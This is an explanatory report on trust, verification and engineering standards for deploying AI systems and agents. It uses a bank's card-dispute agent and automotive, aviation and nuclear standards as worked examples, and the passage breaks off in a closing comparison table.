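# Trust and verification standards for deploying AI across companies

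## What it means to assure an AI system

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system and presenting it as an argument, so that people who did not build the system can judge whether it is fit for a particular use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Engineers have done similar work for decades on aircraft controls, medical devices and household appliances. The work is harder for AI systems, and harder still for AI agents, which take actions such as making payments or changing records with little or no human approval of each step.

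A bank that wants to automate card disputes might use an AI agent from an outside supplier. When a customer complains that goods never arrived, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the payment, exchanges evidence with the merchant's agent, and then refunds the customer or refuses. The supplier is the system's developer, and the bank is its deployer, the company that puts it to use. The bank's managers, its regulator and the merchants all have to decide how much to rely on an agent whose inner workings none of them can read.

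### Trust and the evidence for it

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. A driver may trust brakes that are about to fail, and a nervous passenger may distrust a sound aircraft. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British government's defence laboratory, organisations without enough assurance either use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, and miss the benefit. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an article for the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the goal "calibrated trust", a realistic view of what a system can and cannot do. A survey in which the bank's customers praise the dispute agent measures their trust but provides no evidence that the agent decides disputes correctly.

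Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim. A used-car buyer who reads the service history and pays a mechanic to inspect the car has reason to believe it is roadworthy, though no guarantee. The service history is evidence about process (how the owner looked after the car), and the mechanic's findings are evidence about the product. Dstl expect an assurance argument to use both, and to include evidence against the system as well as for it. In their view, assessors who have found nothing wrong probably have not looked hard enough. In safety engineering, the finished argument is called a safety case.

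Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, has an example that illustrates the difference, although it uses the example for another purpose. A standard for coffee pots covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element. A laboratory can verify that a pot meets this standard, but the pot may still shock its owner. Validation should reveal the omission. Similarly, the bank could verify that its agent applies the written refund policy exactly, but miss that the policy has no provision for a customer whose card was used by a relative.

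Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency relies on independent certifiers to ensure that the ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator is accurate. Accreditation is a statement by an authority that a certifier or laboratory is itself competent, impartial and consistent. Similarly, an authority approves the garages that certify cars as roadworthy.

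For AI, this upper level is still limited. In September 2025, the UK government found some certifications of skill in AI assurance, but none from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Even a certificate from an accredited body has limits. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, includes a note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

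The same vocabulary can mislead buyers. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about things that have already happened, such as test results, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. A supplier who calls an agent "verified" may therefore mean that the agent meets its specification, or only that the reported test scores are genuine. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research for the UK government, notes that British organisations use assurance terms inconsistently and that usage also differs between countries. The bank should ask which meaning its supplier intends.

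### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets a standard or a law. ISO and IEC classify these procedures by the assessor's relationship to the thing assessed.

| Assessment | Who assesses | In the bank's case | Who mainly relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The provider, or a consultant under its control | The supplier tests its own agent and declares that it conforms | The supplier's managers, and buyers when a failure would do little harm |
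| Second-party | Someone with a user's interest in the system | The bank runs the agent on old disputes whose right answer it knows | The bank itself |
| Third-party | A body independent of the provider, with no user's interest | An outside evaluator tests the agent | Regulators, the public, and buyers who cannot test for themselves |

An assessment's category depends on who controls it, regardless of which organization the assessor works for. A consulting firm that audits the supplier on the supplier's behalf and under its direction is doing first-party work. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as an example of second parties because these regulators represent users' interests. It is harder to determine how independent a paid auditor can be, and this question becomes pressing for the companies that build the most capable models.

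Carnahan and Phelps consider first-party assessment, in which a supplier makes its own declaration, suitable where the consequences of a failure are low, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. That description fits a mistaken refund fairly well, but it is a bad fit for thousands of wrongful refusals, which customers may never contest.

The public seems to want someone other than the developer to check AI systems. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, summarises focus groups in which 35 participants stressed independent assessment and distrusted checks made only by profit-seeking developers. With so few participants, this is weak evidence, and it concerns only trust. Companies, meanwhile, buy little outside assurance. Pratt attributes the low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness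 of what assessors offer, worries about exposing proprietary systems, and poor knowledge of the risks of newer systems.

### Laws, standards and guidance

A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state enforces it. A standard is a document of rules or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless something else compels them. Guidance, such as Dstl's guide, is advice. No company could be certified as conforming to Dstl's guide, because it explains principles and sets no requirements that an assessor could check.

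Standards also differ in whether they specify performance or design. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a standard that states the pressure a water pipe must withstand with one that requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. They prefer performance standards, which let the maker use steel instead. That preference matters more for AI than for plumbing, because a standard that prescribes an AI technique may be obsolete soon after publication.

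A voluntary standard becomes binding in practice in several ways. A regulator can make it a condition of doing business. The US workplace safety agency OSHA, for example, recognises private laboratories to test and certify equipment, and requires them to comply with two ISO/IEC standards, 17025 for testing and 17065 for certification. A government can also replace a voluntary arrangement with a rule. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) records that this happened with automatic emergency braking in the United States. Customers can also insist on a standard, and a supplier that cannot sell to banks without meeting it has no real choice. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, investors now require assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers weigh it in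 coverage decisions, and procurement teams are beginning to write AI governance into contracts.

The bank will struggle to find a standard worth writing into the contract. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for AI systems, and for those who assure them, were still developing. Standards for AI agents are further behind. Pratt describes ISO's work on guidance for agents as being at an early roadmapping stage.

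### Why learned systems strain conventional assurance

In conventional software, engineers start from a requirement, break it into smaller and more exact ones, write code for each, and check the code against the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance. The classical approach also requires a near-complete understanding of how every critical component behaves, which they consider unattainable for machine learning.

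Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing down what such an argument must establish:

D, S ⊨ R

D, S ⊨ R means that the requirement R holds whenever the assumptions about the world, D, and the specification of the machine, S, both hold. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use this relation to study a simple automated braking system with two parts. The first is a pedestrian detector, a model trained on labelled images. The second is a controller that follows fixed rules and brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set safety threshold.

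The controller suits conventional assurance. Its specification is short, a reviewer can read the code, and an engineer can check every combination of inputs to show that the controller issues the brake command whenever it should. If the threshold is wrong, the engineer changes it and rechecks whatever depends on it.

None of this works for the detector. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so the training pictures take its place. Dstl notes that training data express the requirements only partly and imprecisely. Anything missing from the pictures is also missing from the specification. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites a skateboarder whom detection algorithms ignored for moving faster than the walkers in the training data. No programmer wrote a rule to ignore skateboarders, so a reviewer would not find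 one in the code.

Bennaceur and colleagues found the same problem when they tested their braking system in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrian's size while holding the weather and the contrast of clothing fixed. The system detected adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The controller had no defect. It brakes for the pedestrians that the detector reports, and the detector reported none, so even perfect verification of the controller would not have prevented a collision.

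One repair used a larger model with different decision thresholds. The car missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often, and it still braked late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to slower processing, but that explanation looks incomplete, because the extra 1.6 milliseconds per image amount to about two centimetres of travel at 50 kilometres an hour. Such uncertainty about the cause of a fault is typical of learned systems. In normal weather, retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut the collision rate from 100% to zero in the scenes that had failed, while retraining on 50 examples had almost no effect. Another repair left the model unchanged but had the car start braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85%. The car then hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

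These are small counts from a simplified simulation, and the percentages would not carry over to a real road, though the kind of repair probably would. There was no faulty line of code to correct, so the engineers had to adjust data, thresholds or the surrounding rules and then run the scenes again.

Learned systems can also be unstable. A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can alter the output, whereas the controller's behaviour changes only at thresholds its designers chose. Instability can arise without tampering. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of the person ahead.

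An update that improves a model at one task can make it worse at another. For example, retraining a model to detect children adjusts numerical settings that it also uses to detect adults. Dstl advises retesting after every change of data, algorithm or hardware. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a model that keeps learning after deployment changes its own specification, which widens the gap between what its designers intended and what they wrote down. For the bank, this means that a supplier's update can invalidate last month's test results even if the refund policy hasn't changed.

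Researchers are working on these gaps, but few expect to close them entirely. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose using causal models of the system and its surroundings to make requirements more complete. They accept that some uncertainty will remain because the system and its environment are complex, and they want assurance arguments to state how strong each claim is.

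### What an agent adds

The pedestrian detector has one narrow job, while an agent's task is open-ended. The bank gives the agent a dispute to resolve, and the agent decides which records to search, what to request from the merchant, and when to stop. Two disputes that look alike can lead to quite different sequences of actions, and no tester can list them all in advance.

Agents also use tools, which are other software they can operate, such as the bank's payment system. An agent's error can therefore be a completed payment, whereas a detector's error is a wrong label that another component may still catch. Pratt warns that failures in planning, tool use and execution may go unseen. For example, the dispute agent might misread a date, retrieve and refund the wrong transaction, and file a closing note, with each step looking normal to anyone who glanced at the log.

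Its actions also affect other companies. Each refund takes money from a merchant who never chose the bank's supplier, and the merchant's own agent reacts to whatever the bank's agent sends. Dstl ask which system is at fault, and which should change, when two systems work well in isolation and fail only in combination. In 2021 they had no good answer. Instructing every system to give way does not solve the problem, because an opponent can exploit a system that always yields. For example, if a dispute agent conceded whenever the other side persisted, merchants would soon learn to persist.

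A company preparing to use an agent first defines the task, the conditions in which the agent may act and the failure rate it can accept. It then chooses an engineering standard strict enough for the harm the agent could cause, builds a safety case on that basis and gathers test results to support it. Next, it seeks any approval the law or its regulator requires, and uses contracts and outside auditors to cover what it cannot inspect itself. The company is ready to let the agent deal with other companies' agents only after these steps, and safety in those dealings also depends on controls that competing developers share.

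## Setting the system's task, limits and acceptable failure rate

The bank can test its dispute agent once it has written down what the agent should do, under which conditions, and how often it may fail. A general claim that the agent is "trustworthy" is too vague to test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template claim for the US Department of Defense, which states that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". The bank has to fill in the scope, the outcomes and the meaning of "unacceptable". A first attempt, with illustrative figures, might look like this.

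| Part of the claim | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide card disputes under the bank's refund policy, about one million a year |
| Operating domain | Purchases of up to $500, in dollars, less than 120 days old, with the complaint in English |
| Authority | Refund the disputed sum to the card that paid, or refuse and close the case; no other payments and no changes to customer records |
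| Harm | A wrongful settlement: a refund the merchant did not owe, or a refusal of one the customer was due |
| Fallback | Stop, and pass the case to a clerk with the evidence so far |
| Target | At most 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000 |

The bank has to describe the task in more detail for an AI agent than it would for a clerk. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that people are good at filling in the gaps in a loosely stated goal. A developer who automates the work leaves those decisions to a machine. A clerk told to settle disputes fairly knows not to refund the same purchase twice, but the bank has to write that rule down for the agent and then check that the agent follows it.

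The agent's authority is what it can do in the cases its domain allows it to take. The bank can enforce many of the limits on that authority in its payment system, which can block any refund above $500 even if the agent requests it.

### The operating domain

An operating domain is the set of tasks and conditions for which evidence shows a system to be fit. The system must not act outside it. Car makers call it the operational design domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), describes choosing the level of detail as the hard part. An office robot's domain might include "walls" and "doors", but some sensors cannot detect a translucent door, so the domain should specify materials too. Too much detail, however, creates too many combinations to analyse one by one. Ten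 features with four possible values each give more than a million.

A common error is to draw a boundary that nobody can monitor. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot detect when it has left its permitted conditions. "Routine consumer disputes" would be an equally bad boundary for the bank. Limits on the amount, currency and age of the purchase are better because ordinary software can check them before the agent opens the case.

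When a system can't observe a condition directly, it needs a substitute that it can observe. In one of the York examples, a car with a rainfall limit treats the point at which its fast wipers come on as that limit. The wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit, so the car errs on the safe side. The bank's agent can't detect whether a customer's relative used the card, but it could pass to a clerk every case in which a customer denies a purchase made from their own phone. For this boundary to work, the bank would have to accept that some honest complaints go to a clerk unnecessarily.

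The agent will still leave its domain sometimes, so the bank needs a fallback. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again, and a satellite that loses contact can turn its panels to the sun and wait for commands. Handing over to a person is often the obvious choice, but it can fail if the person isn't ready, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example of a ship that returns control to an unprepared crew. Stopping also carries a risk for the bank, because card schemes set deadlines and a party that misses one can lose by default. If 2% of disputes fall outside the domain, clerks will receive 20,000 a year, or about 80 each working day, and the bank has to employ enough clerks to handle them.

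A system with a partial fault may only need to operate in a smaller domain. A passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail can still carry people to safety at low speed. Similarly, an agent that loses access to delivery records could continue to settle complaints about duplicate charges, which do not require those records.

### Finding the hazards

Kapusta and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and risk as a combination of the harm's severity and probability. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards before they cause harm. One old technique applies a list of guide words to each step of a process. The list in a manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, includes "no", "more", "reverse" and "early". For a refund, "no" could mean a payment that never leaves the bank, "more" a double payment, "reverse" a charge to the customer instead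 of the merchant, and "early" a refund issued before the merchant has replied.

Hawkins and colleagues add a technique for systems that make their own decisions. At each decision, analysts list what might be true, what the system might believe, and what it might then do. Part of such a list for a customer who reports a missing parcel might be:

| Did the parcel arrive? | What the agent concludes | What it does | Result |
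|---|---|---|---|
| No | It did not | Refunds | Correct |
| No | It did | Refuses | Customer loses up to $500 |
| No | It did not | Refuses | Customer loses up to $500 |
| Yes | It did not | Refunds | Merchant loses up to $500 |
| Yes | It did not | Asks for more evidence | Delay |

In the third row, the agent has the facts right but still makes the wrong decision, like an insulin pump that registers a rise in blood sugar but doesn't change the dose. This fault is easy to miss because a test of how well the agent reads evidence would not reveal it.

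### How rare a failure must be

Once analysts know the hazards, they can use integrity levels to set how rigorous the development and evidence must be, based on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, has four levels, each ten times more demanding than the one below.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous operation | Chance of failure per demand, with at most one demand a year |
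|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A machine running continuously fails dangerously about once in 11 years at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and about once in 114,000 years at 10⁻⁹. The per-demand column is for equipment that mostly waits, such as an emergency shut-off valve. Engineers calculate the acceptable failure rate per demand by dividing the accident rate they can tolerate by the rate at which the equipment has to act. If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every two years, and the owner will tolerate one rupture in 1,000 years, the valve may fail on at most 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of demands, which is level 2.

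The agent receives a dispute about every 32 seconds, so the hourly column applies, not the per-demand one. The bank's target of 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000 allows 100 a year, or about one every 88 hours, which is more than a thousand times too frequent for level 1. That rate may be acceptable for $500 refunds, since IEC 61508 is about physical danger, but a supplier should not advertise the agent as "level 3" because 1 in 10,000 matches that level in the per-demand column.

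Aviation has a stricter figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition that could be catastrophic. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the starting point is less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 such failure conditions, so each one gets a hundredth of the total. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA also treats failures with a common cause as one failure, and it intends the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not to replace it.

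Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, engineers grade each hazard on three scores instead of starting from a failure rate. They score how severe the injury could be (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). The scores combine into a grade from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Total brake failure at speed gets the worst score on all three, so it is graded D. If any one score were a step better, the grade would be C. Controllability is awkward to score for autonomous systems, because a driverless car has no driver to step in when something fails. The bank's agent has the same problem when no clerk sees a refusal and the customer does not contest it.

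### Three rules for acceptable risk

Setting an integrity level requires first deciding how much harm is tolerable. British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at HSE, the British safety regulator, says a precaution is required unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate for preventing five bruised knees, but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. Employers may therefore have to take a precaution even if it costs more than it saves. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested cost ceiling of ten times the benefit for chemical sites, and required action on intolerable risks almost regardless of cost.

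ALARP permits whatever harm remains once every reasonable precaution is in place. This can be unfair to the people who bear that harm, especially if someone else benefits. For example, a merchant who loses money to an undeserved refund gains little from what the bank saves on clerks. ALARP also depends on established good practice, which hardly exists yet for AI agents, so the bank would have to argue from first principles that its precautions are sufficient.

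A second rule requires a system to be no worse than a competent human. The UN's rules for automated driving adopt this standard, as UN News (2026) reported in June. The British government also adopts it in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles. The government considers a "careful and competent" driver better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It decided against a numerical target because Britain has too few self-driving cars to provide evidence for one, risks differ between types of road, and crash statistics become available only after approval. Assessors would instead look at a car's behaviour, such as how it anticipates hazards. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

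This rule permits any accident that a careful person might also have had. It can be unfair to the victims of accidents that a machine could easily have avoided, and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for that reason. Others replied that a higher standard would delay cars that could already save lives.

The third rule, that a system should be safer than humans on average, is the most likely to be unfair, because it lets a company reduce total harm while shifting what remains onto fewer people. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Suppose the bank's clerks wrongly settle 200 disputes in a million, spread evenly, while the agent wrongly settles only 100, all of them among the 50,000 disputes from customers who write in imperfect English. The overall error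 rate is halved, but the number of errors affecting those customers rises tenfold, from 10 to 100.

The British draft deals with this by adding that self-driving cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The bank could likewise require the agent to be no worse than a competent clerk for any sizeable group of customers or merchants, and then apply ALARP to the errors that remain. This is harder to meet than requiring only a better average than the clerk's, but the bank could defend it far more easily to someone the agent has wronged.

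### When the bank's sum fails

At the bank's target of 1 wrongful settlement in 10,000, one million disputes a year would produce 100 wrongful settlements. At $500 each, these would cost at most $50,000 a year, excluding customers' time and any overdraft fees. A manager might reasonably accept that in exchange for much lower staff costs.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but every dispute goes through the same agent, so a flaw in the agent is present in every case. If fraudsters found wording that always won a refund, all million disputes could go wrong, at a cost of up to $500 million. Even if the chance of that were only 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss would be $500,000, ten times the original figure. The bank would not lose that amount each year. It would have many years with no such loss and then one that might ruin it. The loss could also exceed $500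 million, because fraudsters could file new disputes.

The FAA's approach to common causes is more useful here than requiring a lower failure rate. The bank should assume that such a flaw exists and limit the damage it can do. If the payment system stops the agent after $1 million of refunds in a day, and staff notice the fraud within three days, the loss is at most $3 million. A flaw that made the agent refuse every customer's claim would never trigger this cap, so the bank also needs an alarm on the refusal rate.

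The other common error is to choose a target because the system can already meet it. Suppose the agent made 1 wrongful settlement in 2,000 in the supplier's trials, and the bank adopts that rate as its target. The agent passes, but the bank has accepted 500 wrongful settlements a year without asking whether its customers and merchants should have to bear them. The bank should base the target on the harm that wrongful settlements cause. If it can't gather enough evidence that the agent meets that target, which may take tens of thousands of test cases, it should keep the target and give the agent less to do, for example by lowering the agent's dollar limit to $50 or having clerks review every refusal.

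## Engineering standards for AI in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant

Engineering standards give a company an accepted way to build a system that meets the target it has set. They list the work a developer must do and the records it must keep. The main standards for cars, aircraft and industrial plant began with conventional software, and all assume that somebody can write down what each part should do. Engineers then look for departures from that description, which they call faults, and remove them. Nobody can write such a description for a pedestrian detector, so standards bodies have started to add documents about systems that cause harm without any fault.

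### Four car standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car is travelling into low sun at 50 kilometres an hour while a child stands at the kerb. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the detector reports no pedestrian. The child steps out and the car hits her.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, corrupted memory or a programming error. Engineers refine the car's safety requirements into code in the conventional way, then test in the opposite order, from the code to the components to the whole car, checking each against its own requirements. An investigator who applied ISO 26262 to the accident would check whether the camera dropped pictures, the processor garbled them or the controller ignored a detection, and would find that none of these happened.

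The detector is a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. According to *Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2026), an unsigned research report, training starts from random settings, so the same procedure run twice can produce two detectors with different weaknesses. The drafters of a third edition of ISO 26262 are working on how to accommodate AI.

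ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a car that works as designed. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that ISO 26262 is about whether engineers built the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 is about whether that function is safe enough. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. A short pedestrian in low sun was an unknown, unsafe scenario. The team tries to reduce the number of such scenarios by searching for "triggering conditions", circumstances that turn a limitation into a danger. If the team had found this one, it could have added a radar, slowed the car in glare, or kept it off the road at that hour. The method's weakness is that a team cannot count the dangerous scenarios it has missed.

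ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies both ideas to AI inside a vehicle. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. Under it, engineers turn a requirement on the car, such as stopping for any pedestrian ahead, into a requirement on the detector, such as finding anyone taller than 80 centimetres within 40 metres. They then derive requirements on the data, such as having enough labelled pictures of backlit children and separate sets for training and testing. After the accident, the team might find that the training set had hardly any such pictures, which ISO calls an insufficiency. In All About Industries, Ricardo Camacho of Parasoft, a company that sells software-testing tools, compares an insufficiency to a map that is incomplete because it lacks a road, but not defective.

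Camacho also warns against relying on a single accuracy figure, and arithmetic supports the warning. At 30 pictures a second, a detector that is right on 99.9% of pictures makes an error about every 33 seconds. Scattered errors do little harm, because another picture arrives almost at once. But a detector that misses the same child for two seconds makes 60 errors in a row, and if it makes no other errors in an hour of driving, it still scores 99.94%. A useful requirement therefore limits the number of consecutive misses and sets a separate limit for children.

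ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set the limit. It states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, and offers principles for an argument specific to each project. A buyer who knows that a detector conforms to the specification therefore still doesn't know how many children the detector misses. The specification also doesn't cover AI that runs outside the vehicle, so if a car uses advice from AI on a remote server, that AI needs other evidence.

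UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, applies to autonomous products as a whole. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, including machine learning, data, interaction with people and changes over the product's life. It doesn't prescribe a set of integrity levels, but developers must show that their approach is adequate for the risk. For a driverless car that might fail to detect a child in glare, an assessor would examine the developer's claims about that hazard, the evidence for them, and how the car would cope with no driver to take over. If the case didn't mention glare, the assessor could reject it as incomplete. Acceptance would mean that the argument is well made, but wouldn't show that the car will detect a child in glare.

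### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, which the American, European and Canadian regulators recognise. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Two of its requirements are hard to apply to neural networks.

Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. A reviewer can then spot a requirement that nobody implemented, or code that serves no stated purpose. An engineer can trace the short program that does a neural network's arithmetic, but the network's behaviour comes from its learned numbers, and no particular number corresponds to a requirement such as recognising a runway sign.

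DO-178C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, three tests are enough for the vehicle rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the vehicle is moving".

| Obstacle near? | Moving? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake |
| No | Yes | Don't brake |
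| Yes | No | Don't brake |

If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would fail. A neural network runs essentially the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so one photograph of an empty runway can exercise nearly all the code. Coverage can therefore approach 100% before the tester has shown the network any signs.

*Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems* reports that, as of March 2026, regulators had certified machine learning in aircraft only at level D or below, although researchers had tried methods for a runway-sign detector up to level B.

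Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, have been working on the gap since 2019. Under their joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), engineers draw a boundary around the learned model and the software that prepares its data, and treat the contents as one unit. They follow new objectives for data, training and performance inside the boundary, while DO-178C and the other existing standards continue to apply outside it.

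The committee limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and to level C or below. A level C failure might injure people or overload the crew but shouldn't kill anyone. A developer begins with a hazard assessment and can't use the standard if the result is level A or B. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting guidance and worked uses are planned for mid-2027. At the start of December 2026, a supplier could claim to follow the draft but not to conform to a published standard.

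EASA, the European aviation regulator, is writing its own rules for AI. EASA (2026) grades AI systems by the role people play: level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular kinds of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft paper that extends its guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

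EASA addresses the tracing problem by adding checks on how the model is developed. Before training, engineers set requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them. They train the model, freeze it once it passes its tests, and transfer it to the aircraft's computer. They then test it again, because that computer may have less memory or round numbers differently, which can change the model's outputs.

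*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* makes a fair criticism of this approach. 

According to the 2026 paper, EASA sets objectives but has no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two developers could therefore offer quite different evidence for the same objective, and the regulator would have to judge each submission on its merits.

### Industrial plant and nuclear sites

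IEC 61508 separates two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out and fails at random, so engineers estimate a failure rate and add backup components. Programming errors are in the software from the start and cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so developers use stricter methods at higher integrity levels to keep errors out.

Failures of learned components don't fit well into either of the usual categories, random or systematic. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, examined the problem for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) classes AI failures as systematic in principle, like those of software. Since nobody can describe in advance which inputs will cause them, engineers in practice have to treat them as random. Redundancy, the usual remedy for random failure, then works badly. A second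 shut-off valve helps because two valves rarely jam at the same time, but if a detector misses a child, an identical copy given the same input will miss the child too.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI performs the safety function, as when a camera system stops a robot arm because a hand is in the way.
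- Conventional equipment guards a machine that AI controls, as when a thermostat cuts the power to an AI-controlled furnace.
- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function, as when a language model writes the code for a shut-off valve.

Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant may have such code without knowing it.

TR 5469 is a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, will do. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to be used alongside existing safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

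British nuclear regulation starts from the outcome a site must achieve, which leaves more room for new technology. Adelard's earlier study for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that the guidance beneath them needed interpreting for AI. Operators normally justify a computer-based safety system by showing that its developer followed good practice and by having someone independent examine the result. Adelard found that AI weakens both methods, because good practice for training models is unsettled and soon goes out of date, and independent examiners can do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

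Adelard proposes grading AI by whether it gives information, gives advice, exercises limited control (such as adjusting one valve within a set range), or plans and carries out complex actions by itself. The consultants recommend developing assurance methods for the first three grades before attempting full autonomy. They also say an operator can justify an AI component by showing that its failure would do no harm, that something else would prevent the harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. A robot that enters a highly radioactive room in place of a worker might qualify on the last ground.

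ONR (2026) reported in May on workshops held to try out its approach with industry. More than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four examples. The findings aren't a formal regulatory position, so an operator can't cite them as approval.

### Learning after deployment

If a model keeps learning in use, its developer would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Freezing the model also has a drawback, because sensors age and conditions drift from the training data. The practical compromise is to collect data in use, retrain the model elsewhere, test it again in full, and release it as a new version.

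| Standard | Scope | Status, early December 2026 | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of car electronics | 2018 edition current; third in preparation | No provision; a retrained model needs fresh verification |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from cars that work as designed | Published 2022 | No separate rule; hazards found in use reopen the analysis |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI inside road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Monitoring in use and controlled updates |
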